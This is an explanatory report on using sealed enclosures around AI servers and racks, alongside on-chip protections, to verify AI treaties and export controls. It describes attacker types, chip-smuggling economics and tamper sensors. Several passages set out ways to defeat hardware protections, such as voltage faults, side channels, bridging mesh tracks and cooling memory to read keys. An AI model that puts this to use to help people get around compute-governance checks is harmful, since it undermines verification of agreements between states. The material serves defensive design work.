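# Secure Enclosures Around AI Servers and Racks as an Alternative to Tamper-Resistant Chips

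## AI servers, racks and the attackers they must withstand

A secure enclosure is a housing that protects electronic equipment from anyone who physically possesses it. For decades, engineers have fitted small ones around cryptographic coprocessors, the chips that store and use secret keys. AI governance researchers now propose much larger ones for the machines that train and run AI models.

Governments that fear what advanced AI could do may agree to limit it, for example by capping the computation used to train a single model, and each will then want proof that the others are keeping to the cap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls the state that has to show its compliance the Prover and the state or body that checks it the Verifier. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) look for this proof in accelerators, the processors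 specialised for AI computation, because advanced training takes large numbers of them and only a few firms make them. But the accelerators are in the Prover's own data centres, where its engineers can open, probe and rewire the machines whenever they like.

One answer is to leave the accelerators largely unchanged and seal whole servers or racks inside an enclosure, along with a processor that checks how the Prover uses them. If someone breaks in, sensors detect the intrusion, and a circuit erases the secret keys inside or disables the hardware. A machine without its keys cannot sign an attestation, which is a statement about its identity and the software it is running, so the Verifier stops trusting it.

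In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) use the name flexHEG for such an enclosure combined with a checking processor, which they call the guarantee processor. Their basic design puts one AI chip and its memory in each enclosure, though they also allow several chips under a single guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne also consider enclosures around a circuit board, a tray of accelerators, a rack, or even an entire data centre. In each case, the enclosure wall is the secure boundary, so the Prover cannot reach the hardware inside it and the Verifier trusts nothing outside it.

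### From the die to the rack

NVIDIA's NVL72, a rack first shipped in 2024, is an example of what a secure enclosure would have to surround. Its smallest relevant part is the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. A package connects the die to its memory and to the circuit board underneath. Data moves fastest inside the package and more slowly with each step outwards. For the H100, an older NVIDIA accelerator, Petrie and Aarne give about 3 terabytes a second between processor and memory, 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink (NVIDIA's link between accelerators) and 128 gigabytes a second on the route to the wider network. A device that inspects or encrypts everything crossing the secure boundary therefore has less data to process each second when the boundary is further out.

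In the first version of the NVL72, the GB200, each board carries two accelerators and one general-purpose processor. Two boards go into a compute tray, a flat metal case about 4.4 centimetres high. NVIDIA's *Hardware*, a reference page for the machine, lists the tray's other contents: four cards for the network that joins racks into a cluster, two more processors for storage and management traffic, five solid-state drives, and a baseboard management controller, which is a small computer that lets operators supervise the tray remotely. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a guarantee processor could replace a network card or the management controller, since operators can swap either without changing the accelerators.

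The rack's 72 accelerators sit in eighteen compute trays. Nine switch trays connect them through a backplane of copper cables at the rear, so that every accelerator can exchange data with every other. Power shelves convert the building's alternating current to about 50 volts of direct current and feed it to the trays through a metal bus bar. Manifolds carry coolant up and down the rack to cold plates on the processors, while fans blow air over storage drives and other parts. The rack draws about 120 kilowatts, according to NVIDIA, and the accelerators account for most of it. At up to 1,200 watts each, they give off up to about 86 kilowatts of heat, all of which has to leave through any wall around them.

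The racks of 2026 keep the same layout, but their trays are different inside. According to NVIDIA, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which it planned to ship in the second half of the year, has the same 72 accelerators, 18 compute trays and nine switch trays. The trays no longer contain cables, hoses or fans, and liquid can carry away all the heat. Assembling a compute tray takes five minutes instead of nearly two hours, and technicians can replace a switch tray while the rest of the rack keeps running. A tray without fans is easier to seal because its walls need no air holes. The quick servicing helps much less with sealing, since it depends on technicians being able to slide trays in and out at will.

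Racks are also growing denser. Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown* puts the new rack at about 190 to 230 kilowatts, although Spheron's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Guide* warns that NVIDIA has not confirmed the wattages. Converge Digest's *Dell Unveils Vera Rubin Rack Supporting 144 GPUs* reports that Dell has announced a rack for 144 accelerators and more than 300 kilowatts. NVIDIA also plans a 144-accelerator rack, as well as a system that joins eight racks through NVLink so that 576 accelerators work as one machine. Some of that system's fastest connections would run between racks, so an enclosure around a single rack would have to let them through.

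### Resisting, revealing and responding to tampering

Proposals often call the enclosure "tamper-proof", a term that blurs three different properties. A tamper-resistant object is hard to interfere with, whether or not interference leaves a trace. Breaking into a bank safe, for example, takes skill and time, but a thief who works out the combination can close the door behind him and leave no sign. A tamper-evident object may be easy to open but shows afterwards that someone has opened it, like the foil under the cap of a medicine bottle. A tamper-responding object senses interference as it happens and acts immediately. Metering companies have long protected their devices against customers who would roll back the reading, and household electricity and water meters can work this way. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Makes a Chip Tamper Proof* describes switches that change state when someone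 opens a case and alert the system inside, which can then take countermeasures.

An enclosure can combine all three, and the choice depends on what the Verifier needs to know. Tamper evidence is useful only if someone looks for it and acts on it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes this point about tamper-evident chips, which help to detect violators but do not prevent tampering, and so also need enforcement. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), written by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggests that tamper evidence may be enough where inspectors can visit the hardware from time to time.

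For Petrie and Aarne, the protection needed depends on whether the Prover is making a claim about past or future use of its accelerators. Tamper evidence is enough for claims about the past, because a Verifier can disregard reports from a machine that somebody has opened. A promise about future use requires more, because a state that has decided to break its promise will not mind leaving marks on the enclosure. The hardware therefore has to disable itself before the intruder can remove the controls. But a tamper-responding enclosure will probably need a battery and a self-destruct mechanism, and a false alarm could ruin working accelerators.

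### Smugglers, companies and states

In this literature, an "adversary" is anyone who tries to get around a control, and CNAS notes that this can mean a company evading regulation as well as a hostile power. Its report distinguishes minimally adversarial settings from covertly adversarial ones, where the adversary cheats only if it expects to escape detection, and openly adversarial ones, where it no longer cares about being detected.

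Much of the interest in securing AI chips comes from export control, where the attacker is a smuggler. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that NVIDIA chips have reached China through grey markets. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require security mechanisms on exported AI chips, possibly including periodic location checks, and make exporters report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. A smuggler needs to deliver working chips at a profit, so the trade stops being worthwhile if defeating the protection costs more than buyers will pay above the normal price, or destroys too many chips. Evidence of tampering hardly matters to the smuggler once the chips are in a country that inspectors don't visit.

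A company under domestic regulation usually keeps its accelerators in a known place and has a business to lose. Petrie and Aarne treat it as a covert adversary and expect it to involve only a few trusted employees, because each additional one might become a whistleblower. It might buy knowledge of a flaw in the firmware, the low-level code that runs a device, because it could later claim that the exploit was an accident. It might also exploit loose wording in the rules, connect machines it has declared separate, or tamper with a few devices and report them lost when inspectors visit. As a precedent, Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen, where dozens of employees took part in technical changes that let vehicles pass emissions tests they should have failed. The case suggests that a company can keep such a secret among more than a few employees, at least for a while.

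States have far greater resources. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a state cheating covertly could assign hundreds of specialists to the work, since security services already run secret technical operations. The state may also have helped design or manufacture the enclosures, because a treaty partner will want to help make equipment that it has to accept in its own data centres. It could use this role to plant a weakness in advance, such as a wall that a particular kind of laser attack can defeat. Random inspections, foreign intelligence and tamper-evident packaging still limit what the state can do, because it has to keep the operation hidden.

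Those limits no longer apply when a state breaks an agreement openly. Petrie and Aarne imagine thousands of experts searching for flaws and, once they find one, a routine process for disabling the controls on machine after machine. Their staff numbers are judgements, not based on any known operation against protected AI hardware. The distinction between covert and open violation is easier to defend, because a covert violator has to succeed without anyone noticing a failed attempt, while an open violator can ruin some machines in learning how to open the rest.

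Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, ranks attackers differently, from commercial actors to well-resourced non-state actors to nation-states. Commercial actors mostly attack software and firmware. Well-resourced non-state actors can use commercially available equipment to read secrets from a chip's power consumption or to disturb its voltage at a critical moment. States can open chips and alter individual circuits with a focused ion beam, a laboratory tool that cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale. Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to do this to thousands of chips one by one. He considers a backdoor introduced during design or manufacture more dangerous, because it would affect a whole production run. He concludes that protection should make circumvention more expensive than compliance for the two weaker groups and leave detectable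 evidence when the attacker is a state, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect the diversion of nuclear material.

This standard fits the covert state well but offers little against an open violator, because the Verifier already knows about the violation. The concern is then how many accelerators the state can put back to work, and how soon. Ansari's claim that physical attacks do not scale would settle this if true, but he gives no cost per chip to support it, and Petrie and Aarne take the possibility of a repeatable process seriously. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also ask for protection against physical attack by well-resourced actors, potentially including states, in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which grew out of a workshop with hardware-security researchers.

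The Prover also has reason to fear the enclosure, because another state could hide a means of sabotage in it. The sabotage might shut down accelerators on a signal or introduce small errors that slow research. Petrie and Aarne compare this to Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. For this reason, flexHEG's designers want both sides to be able to audit the design, and they cannot rely on secrecy about how the enclosure works, a common practice among makers of secure hardware.

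### Stealing data, falsifying reports and freeing accelerators

How many enclosures an attacker has to defeat depends on their goal, and one may be enough to steal data. In what Petrie and colleagues call controlled deployment, a developer lets another state run its model only inside sealed machines. Each machine that runs the whole model has to hold its weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. An attacker who extracts the weights from one machine can copy them without limit, and disabling the other machines afterwards will not undo the theft.

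Falsifying compliance reports takes more breaches, and the number depends on what the Prover is hiding. A stolen signing key lets the Prover issue false attestations in one machine's name. To conceal a large training run, the Prover has to corrupt the records of every machine that would contradict its account. Petrie and Aarne note that Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 accelerators and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048. At 72 accelerators to a rack, those runs would fill 223 and 29 racks, though newer accelerators could do the same work in fewer racks.

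Random inspection is also more effective when many enclosures have been forced. Suppose a Prover has 10,000 enclosures, and inspectors examine 100 at random and always recognise a forced one. If the Prover has forced one enclosure, the inspectors have a 1 percent chance of finding it. If it has forced 300, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Tamper evidence with random inspection can therefore deter a Prover from hiding a big training run, but it does very little to stop the theft of one set of weights.

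Freeing accelerators from control requires the most breaches. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a state trying to escape a licensing rule might have to modify thousands or millions of accelerators. Whether the attack is practical then depends on the success rate, the supply of equipment, and the time and cost of each modification. This assumes that the attacker has to deal with each enclosure separately. A flaw in the guarantee processor's software could release the whole fleet without anyone opening an enclosure. If the accelerators all depend on the same secret firmware, a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could do the same by leaking a copy.

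## Protection built into each chip

An accelerator has some protection even without an enclosure. Chipmakers added it mostly for commercial reasons, so that customers could trust a rented machine and thieves could not load altered software. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) notes that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA already have many of the features a government would need to restrict their use or check compliance. iPhones use such features to block unauthorised applications. Intel sells licences that unlock extra functions in some of its processors.

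These features usually protect a chip's owner from other people. Under an AI agreement, the owner may want to break in, and can work on the chip in a laboratory for an unlimited time. CNAS warns that chipmakers do not typically design commercial mechanisms to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and that existing ones would need significant hardening.

### Secure boot and secret keys

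An accelerator starts by running a small read-only program that the manufacturer fixed in the silicon, so the owner cannot rewrite it. In secure boot, this program checks the firmware's digital signature before loading it and stops if the signature is not the manufacturer's. The firmware then checks the next layer of software in the same way. This prevents the owner from installing their own firmware that ignores, for example, a cap on computation. The owner can still look for a mistake in the genuine firmware, which takes skilled programmers and ordinary computers rather than laboratory equipment.

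A distant Verifier also needs proof of what software the chip has loaded. The chip computes a fingerprint of each piece of software as it starts, keeps the fingerprints in a protected register, and signs them with a secret key to produce an attestation. Engineers call the parts that everyone has to rely on, such as the read-only program and the key, the "root of trust". *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes how the manufacturer gives each chip its own key and certifies that the key belongs to a genuine chip, so that the signature can be traced back to the manufacturer.

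The manufacturer can write this key into fuses, tiny links on the die that it burns once to record a fixed pattern of ones and zeros. Ordinary software cannot read the fuses, so an attacker has to open the package and examine the die, for example with a scanning electron microscope. These microscopes are expensive, but O'Gara and colleagues note that they are getting cheaper, as are the focused ion beams that can alter circuits.

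A physically unclonable function, or PUF, avoids the need to store a key. One common type uses the chip's own memory cells. When power comes on, each cell tends to settle at one or zero because of random differences in manufacture, and the chip turns the resulting pattern into a key. An attacker who opens an unpowered chip finds no stored key. But the memory cells do not register damage elsewhere on the die, so this kind of PUF does not protect the rest of the chip from tampering, as O'Gara and colleagues point out. An attacker can attack the circuit that enforces the limit without touching the key. Some enclosures build a PUF into the wall, so that a hole in the wall destroys the key.

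The manufacturer, or anyone who obtains a leaked copy of its key for certifying genuine chips, can in principle produce a valid attestation for any software without having a chip. Gloria Z considers this the hardest part of the arrangement to accept, since a treaty partner would have to trust a few companies that may be headquartered in the rival state. A physical unclonable function (PUF) could tie an identity to a particular piece of silicon, but someone would still have to record which identities belong to genuine chips. Outsiders can inspect open designs for roots of trust, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, but this doesn't show whether the factory followed them.

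### Confidential computing and its limits

Cloud customers often have to process sensitive data on machines that another company owns. Confidential computing keeps that company from reading the data. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips. The encryption keys stay in registers that no software can read. Before handing over any data, the customer asks for an attestation and uses it to check that the right program is running.

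NVIDIA offers a version of this on the H100. The accelerator has its own identity and attestation, and it encrypts traffic between itself and the server's general-purpose processor, so a tap on that connection picks up only scrambled data. This protects a customer from a system administrator with full control of the operating system and from other customers on the same machine.

A Verifier could use the same method to confirm that an accelerator is running an approved program without seeing the Prover's data. However, the attestation covers only one virtual machine, a simulated computer running on part of a real one. The operator could start a second virtual machine on the same hardware without disclosing it. Gloria Z gives an example of why even a small amount of hidden capacity would matter. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 accelerators, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second,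 and its owner diverts 1 percent of their capacity. That yields 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, or 10<sup>24</sup> in about 116 days. A treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, sets its strict threshold at 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

Physical attack is a more basic limit, because the designers of trusted execution environments were mainly trying to keep out hostile software and relied on the building's locks and cameras to protect against intruders. In its 2023 paper on confidential computing for Hopper, the H100's generation, NVIDIA did not claim that the chips could resist sophisticated physical attack. By mid-2026 researchers had documented many ways to break confidential computing, and Gloria Z judges that extracting keys through physical access would be comparatively easy for a state under a treaty.

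NVIDIA's newer chips improve on Hopper, but the known improvements do not close this gap. The technology news site TechInformed reports that Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, has stronger attestation and security controls. Better attestation makes it easier to recognise a genuine chip with unaltered firmware, but it does not make the silicon harder to open. NVIDIA also offers remote integrity checks for Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin, through its fleet-monitoring service, but does not claim in its description of the service that either chip withstands physical attack.

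### Voltage faults and protective packaging

A processor calculates reliably only within a narrow range of voltages and clock speeds. A brief disturbance can make it produce a wrong result, which may expose a key or cause it to skip a security check. An attacker can create such disturbances with electronic bench equipment, which costs far less than an ion beam, and sometimes with software alone. In the PlunderVolt attack, researchers misused a performance-tuning setting that adjusts a processor's voltage and frequency, causing errors that leaked keys.

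Chip designers can restrict those settings and place sensors on the die that reset the chip when the voltage or clock goes out of range. They can also make the chip repeat an important check, so that one error does not defeat it. Smart cards and microcontrollers already use these defences, but they draw very little power. AI accelerators draw hundreds of watts, and their consumption can jump when a calculation starts or stops. A sensor sensitive enough to catch every attack might therefore interrupt ordinary training. O'Gara and colleagues say that existing anti-tamper techniques have not been tested extensively on such chips, and that testing them may be difficult without the chip designers' cooperation.

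Other attackers only observe the chip. Its power consumption and timing vary slightly with the data it is processing, and an attacker with suitable measuring equipment can sometimes use these variations to recover a secret. Designers can add noise or make operations take the same time whatever the data, but machine learning has helped attackers defeat some established defences. Governance tools can also expose secrets. Performance counters, which record how much work a processor has done, could help a Verifier compare the declared workload with the real one, but researchers have also used such counters to recover secrets from trusted execution environments.

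A chip's package can make the die harder to reach. A manufacturer can cover sensitive circuits with a mesh of fine wires that triggers an alarm if a wire breaks, or use memory that erases itself when it detects unauthorised access. It can also embed components in materials that are difficult to cut or dissolve. Getting through these layers without destroying the chip takes precision laboratory tools and practice on spare chips. However, a mesh or self-erasing memory needs power, and a chip in a shipping crate has none unless the manufacturer adds a battery or capacitor.

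Packaging also has to withstand people who take the product apart and reassemble it differently. Reports in November 2023 described assembly lines converting consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. O'Gara and colleagues suggest pairing components so that, for example, a processor and its memory check each other's identity and do not work in a new combination. A workshop rebuilding thousands of boards would then have to defeat this check as well as do the soldering.

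Smaller circuits and more layers of metal wiring make a modern die harder to attack, because an intruder has more trouble finding the few circuits that matter. They also make it harder for a Verifier to find a hidden backdoor. Semiconductor factories need instruments for examining and modifying faulty chips, so a state with an advanced chip industry is likely to have the equipment and people who can use it.

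### The smuggler's budget

Export enforcement can rely on weaker protection than a treaty because smugglers need to make a profit. Apart from defeating the protection, their costs are low. CNAS reports that a shell company costs a few thousand dollars to set up, usually within days, while investigators can take years to expose it. In one case, a smuggler bought 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, ran them for a while in a data centre there so that inspectors would see nothing wrong, and then sent them on to China.

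Suppose a smuggler buys an accelerator for $30,000, spends $4,000 on transport and concealment, and resells it for $40,000. These prices are illustrative, and the real premium will vary with the chip and the state of the market. The smuggler's expected profit on each chip he buys is

profit = *s* × $40,000 − $30,000 − $4,000 − *a*

where *s* is the share of chips that survive the removal of their protection and *a* is the cost of removing it from each one. If every chip survives, he can spend up to $6,000 on each before the trade stops paying. If one chip in ten fails, he can spend only $2,000. Once 15 percent fail, he makes nothing even if the attack itself is free. Protection that often ruins the chip can therefore stop him even if it is cheap to attack.

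Larger smugglers can afford more because they spread the cost over more chips. If finding a way to defeat the protection costs $20 million, that comes to about $8,300 a chip for a shipment of 2,400, which is more than the smuggler can pay. For a shipment of 10,000 it comes to $2,000 a chip, which leaves a profit of $40 million if applying the method costs nothing more. Some shipments are that large, according to Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, as reported in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites a count of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks, each with transactions of more than $100 million. Several of them could share the cost of a method or buy it from whoever developed it. Modest protection therefore works best when each chip takes fresh effort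 to break and attackers cannot pool their research.

The calculation is different for a state that wants to use its own accelerators, because it has already paid for them and does not have to find a buyer. If it owns 100,000 and the attack ruins 15 percent, it still has 85,000 free of control. The same $20 million in research adds $200 to the cost of each chip, less than 1 percent of the purchase price in this example. The state can justify spending up to what the extra computation is worth to it, which in an arms race could be far more than the market price.

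### US legislation and NVIDIA's location software

American policy focuses mainly on smugglers. By early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had passed it earlier in the year (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*), and by November it was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee then gave the last approval needed to include it in the final text, people familiar with the negotiations told Eastland (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

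The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes the target as legally sold chips that are later diverted to China. The Senate has passed a separate bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected, which would make smuggling riskier without changing the hardware.

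Some location checks measure how quickly a chip answers. A server at a known place sends a question, and the chip signs its answer with its secret key. Since a signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, an answer that comes back within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than about 1,000 kilometres away by cable. Several servers can narrow the area. An owner can delay the answer, but that only makes the chip look more distant, and a regulator can treat an unexplained delay as a warning. The method depends on the key staying inside the chip, because another device with a stolen key could answer from an approved country while the real chip worked somewhere else.

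NVIDIA first announced its own software as an optional service that customers install themselves to monitor the temperature, power use and errors of their accelerators. The company stressed that the software could only read data and that its chips had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* reported that the software could also use attestation data and network delays to estimate which country a chip was in.

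The software, now called Fleet Intelligence, became compulsory for some customers at the end of November 2026. NVIDIA said it would require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out accelerators) outside the United States to use it. By then the software covered more than 100,000 data-centre accelerators, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Customers can use it to show American export officials the identity and location of their chips, and NVIDIA still checks some sites in person.

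Fleet Intelligence checks each accelerator's integrity once a day or on request. The accelerator signs measurements of its firmware, and an NVIDIA service compares them with expected values. NVIDIA supports these checks only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The software can monitor Hopper chips, including the many H100s already in use, but it cannot attest to their integrity.

The arrangement is suited to customers that want to keep buying from NVIDIA, because a cloud company that removes the software or moves its chips risks an audit and the loss of future supplies. But NVIDIA cannot use the software to switch off chips that turn up in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. Under a treaty, the Verifier also needs to know what a state's accelerators are doing, even if they are exactly where the state said they would be.

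### The case for protecting every die

Protection inside the chip still has two advantages over an enclosure. It is in place when the chip leaves the factory, so nobody has to seal the machine later or guard unprotected parts in the meantime. It also stays with the chip, so an accelerator stolen from a rack and sold abroad still has its secure boot and its key, even though the enclosure was left behind or broken.

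Above all, protection built into each chip can force an attacker to work on each chip separately. Someone who opens an enclosure around an NVL72 may gain access to 72 accelerators at once. If each die has its own key and physical defences, the attacker must still break into all 72 individually, which is one reason to combine enclosures with on-chip protection.

A proposal by Petrie, described by Ansari, takes this idea further by scattering thousands of small security blocks across the die. Each block would check for a valid licence, a signed permission to perform a certain amount of computation, and shut off the essential circuits around it when the allowance ran out. With 10,000 blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each, the total would be under 400 million transistors, or about 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion. An attacker would gain very little by disabling one block, and would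 have to alter the die in many places and repeat the work on each chip.

However, the blocks would have no common shield, and Ansari sees their exposure across the surface as the design's weakness. Nobody had published a working prototype of on-chip metering when he reviewed the field in April 2026, and chipmakers would need years to add it to new products. A cheaper option is to adapt the performance counters that accelerators already have. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined attacker, because firmware can reach the counters, which were designed for finding faults. He would use them in the near term for domestic regulation, where the monitored companies cooperate.

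An attacker who finds a firmware flaw shared by all the chips does not have to work on each one separately. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the design between chips so that no single method works on all of them. They also expect regular replacement to help, since manufacturers can correct known flaws in the next generation and attackers then have to start again. Replacement helps a Verifier only with new chips, because a state that has already bypassed the protection on its old accelerators can keep using them for as long as their output is worth the cost of the electricity.

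## How an enclosure detects tampering and responds

The closest working precedent for a sealed AI server is the cryptographic coprocessor, which erases its keys if someone tries to break in. It is usually an expansion card inside an ordinary server. An enclosure for AI hardware would have to do the same across a much larger and hotter space, and might also have to disable the accelerators inside.

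### Coprocessors certified to FIPS 140 Level 4

The American and Canadian governments use the FIPS 140 standard to certify equipment that holds secret keys. It has four levels, each with stricter requirements than the last. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch et al., 2021) describes a device at each of the top two. Amazon's key-management module has Level 3 physical security, with a hard metal case, a removable cover and an internal switch that triggers the erasure of its keys. IBM's 4767 coprocessor reached Level 4 with a mesh of fine conductors around the electronics, plus voltage and temperature sensors. An intruder who drills through the side of a case may never disturb a switch under the cover, but a Level 4 device has to detect penetration from any direction. It also has to protect its keys when the temperature or voltage leaves the normal range.

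IBM's 4758 card, introduced in August 1997, was the first device to reach the top level. Its hardware and basic software passed Level 4 of FIPS 140-1, the first edition of the standard, in November 1998. A version with weaker tamper detection reached only Level 3. According to Tech Monitor, IBM claimed that the 4758 erased its secrets whenever it sensed penetration, radiation, abnormal voltage, or extreme heat or cold.

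Petrie and Aarne mention that someone broke an older IBM coprocessor. The best-known published attack on one such card, the IBM 4758, went through its software. In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University showed that an insider with access to the card's commands could combine them in a way IBM had not foreseen and extract secret keys without opening the enclosure. According to Staat and colleagues, the security researcher Ross Anderson analysed the same card and found its physical protection good. An attacker could bypass an AI server's enclosure in the same way if the guarantee processor inside accepted a harmful series of commands.

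Private Machines, a company in New York, has come closer to sealing a whole server. Its ENFORCER R1 is a metal box that holds a small motherboard, four memory modules and five solid-state drives. A tamper-sensing membrane surrounds an inner box, and a secure microcontroller monitors the membrane, voltage and temperature. *Certificate #3932* (2021), from NIST, the American standards institute that helps run the certification programme, rates the ENFORCER Level 4 overall. Penumbra Security, a commercial laboratory, did the testing.

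However, Private Machines' *FIPS 140-2 Security Policy* (2021) excludes the server from the certified equipment and requires it to stay switched off. Turning it on invalidates the certificate permanently. The rating is therefore little evidence of how well the membrane and sensors would work around a busy server that heats up and cools down with its workload. HashiCorp's partner page, *Private Machines*, nevertheless describes a related product, the ENFORCER SRX1, as the first "cloud-ready server" certified to Level 4.

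Petrie and Aarne counted four Level 4 devices on sale in April 2025, all from IBM or Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any of them. Some of their certificates have since expired, the ENFORCER R1's on 23 May 2026, according to sec-certs' *ENFORCER R1*, and the IBM 4770's on 21 September 2026, according to NIST's *Certificate #4558*. Expiry is routine and does not mean that anyone found a flaw. The certificate for the older IBM 4767 moved to the historical list only because its term ended, according to NIST's *Certificate #3164*. Private Machines' successor to the R1, the ENFORCER R2, was awaiting review under the newer FIPS 140-3 in September 2025, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2025).

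Level 4 may also be too narrow for an AI agreement because it is meant to protect keys. A thief has little use for a coprocessor without its keys, but an accelerator without its keys can still train a model unless something else stops it.

### Meshes and keys hidden in the wall

The most established sensor is a mesh, a long conductor that runs back and forth across a thin sheet wrapped around the electronics. A circuit inside passes a small current through the conductor and measures its resistance, which jumps if a drill cuts the conductor and falls if a metal tool connects two neighbouring tracks. Other meshes measure capacitance, the amount of charge that conductors hold at a given voltage, which changes when someone damages a conductor or brings metal close to it.

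An attacker might try to avoid detection by uncovering a track on both sides of the intended hole, connecting the two exposed points with a wire, and then cutting between them. The wire has to keep the resistance or capacitance within the range that the circuit accepts. The attacker might also disconnect the mesh and feed the circuit a normal reading. To prevent this, Private Machines' ENFORCER sends a constantly changing random signal across its membrane and checks what arrives at the other end.

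The accepted range cannot be too narrow, because the mesh's resistance changes even without an attack. Copper's resistance rises by about 0.4 percent per degree Celsius, so warming a copper mesh by 20 degrees raises its resistance by about 8 percent. The circuit can correct for this by measuring the temperature or comparing different parts of the mesh. The accepted range must still be wide enough to cover any remaining error, and an attacker can go undetected by keeping changes in resistance within that range.

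Larger enclosures are harder to protect with a mesh. Staat and colleagues worked with a 45 by 76 by 9 centimetre server, which has a surface area of about 0.9 square metres. Covering it with tracks 0.3 millimetres apart would take about 3 kilometres of conductor, and a crack anywhere could set off the alarm. IBM's process for making far smaller enclosures already involves many intricate steps and intensive quality control. A mesh is also brittle and can't be resealed after opening.

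Gaps in the protection can be as damaging as weak sensors. Staat and colleagues cite work by Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, who read card details and PINs from two payment terminals by using needles to reach the signals without triggering the terminals' sensors.

A mesh can also supply an encryption key. The key comes from small random manufacturing differences in the enclosure's wall, just as memory-based physically unclonable functions (PUFs) derive keys from such differences in chips. When the manufacturer seals the enclosure, a circuit measures the capacitance at many points in the mesh, turns the measurements into a key, and encrypts the machine's secrets with it. The circuit then discards the key and recreates it from new measurements each time the machine starts. It corrects the small errors that heat and ageing cause. A hole changes the measurements too much to correct, so the circuit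 produces the wrong key and the secrets stay encrypted.

Such a wall protects a machine in a shipping crate without a battery, because there is no stored key to steal. It is less suited to a running machine. Petrie and Aarne estimate that deriving the key might take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond in about a millisecond. The key also passes through wires and registers while the machine uses it, and an attacker might read it there with a fine probe or a laser. The designer can arrange the wall so that nobody can reach those wires without first destroying the PUF, or add active sensors that work while the machine is on.

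Losing the key disables an accelerator only if the accelerator needs the encrypted secrets to work. Petrie and Aarne suggest encrypting its firmware or the settings that tune it. A single leak could expose firmware that accelerators share, so encrypting settings unique to each accelerator should give better protection, provided that the attacker cannot work out the settings by testing the chip.

### Light, temperature, radiation and voltage

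Other sensors detect attacks that might leave the mesh intact. A light sensor inside the dark enclosure detects when it is opened. Voltage sensors detect the brief disturbances that can make a processor skip a security check, and radiation sensors can detect attempts to X-ray the enclosure. Temperature sensors detect extreme cold, which can make memory chips retain data after they lose power, giving an attacker time to read the keys. Petrie and Aarne also suggest measuring how fast the temperature changes, since an attacker may cool the enclosure faster than normal operation ever would.

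An enclosure's sensors, like voltage sensors on an accelerator's die, need limits loose enough that ordinary training doesn't set off the alarm. Accelerators heat up when a training run begins and cool down when it stops, so the temperature limits must allow for these changes, and a careful attacker could exploit that slack.

Petrie and Aarne recommend a network of separate sensors, each able to trigger the response, so that an attacker cannot disable the whole system at one point. Each sensor also adds false alarms. If ten independent sensors each raise one false alarm in a thousand years, the enclosure has one about every hundred years. Requiring two sensors to agree would make false alarms much rarer, but an attacker could then get in by deceiving all but one sensor.

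### Radio waves inside a running server

Radio can monitor a whole server without wrapping it in a mesh. A metal case reflects radio waves, so a signal sent between two antennas inside it travels by many routes, bouncing off the walls, boards and cables. A metal object pushed into the case changes some of those routes, which changes the signal received. Staat and colleagues call their version an anti-tamper radio.

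They placed two antennas inside the case and connected them to a vector network analyser, a laboratory instrument that measures how a signal changes between two points. It tested 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz in about a quarter of a second and recorded the strength of the received signal at each. The team averaged ten of these measurements and compared the result with a reference taken when the case was known to be intact. At each frequency, the difference was

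*d* = 1 − 2*HR* / (*H*² + *R*²)

where *H* is the new signal strength and *R* is the reference. If the strength has not changed, *d* is zero. If it has halved, *d* is 0.2. The system averages *d* across the frequencies and raises an alarm when the average exceeds a chosen threshold.

The first tests used an empty aluminium box with 416 small holes in its lid. A robot lowered medical needles through the holes, and the radio could detect a needle only 0.1 millimetres thick at a depth of 16 millimetres. The radio was much less sensitive just inside the lid, because radio waves of these lengths are weak close to a metal wall. A 0.3-millimetre needle had no noticeable effect until it was about 10 millimetres deep. Putting a computer motherboard or a radio-absorbing mat in the box also reduced the needle's effect.

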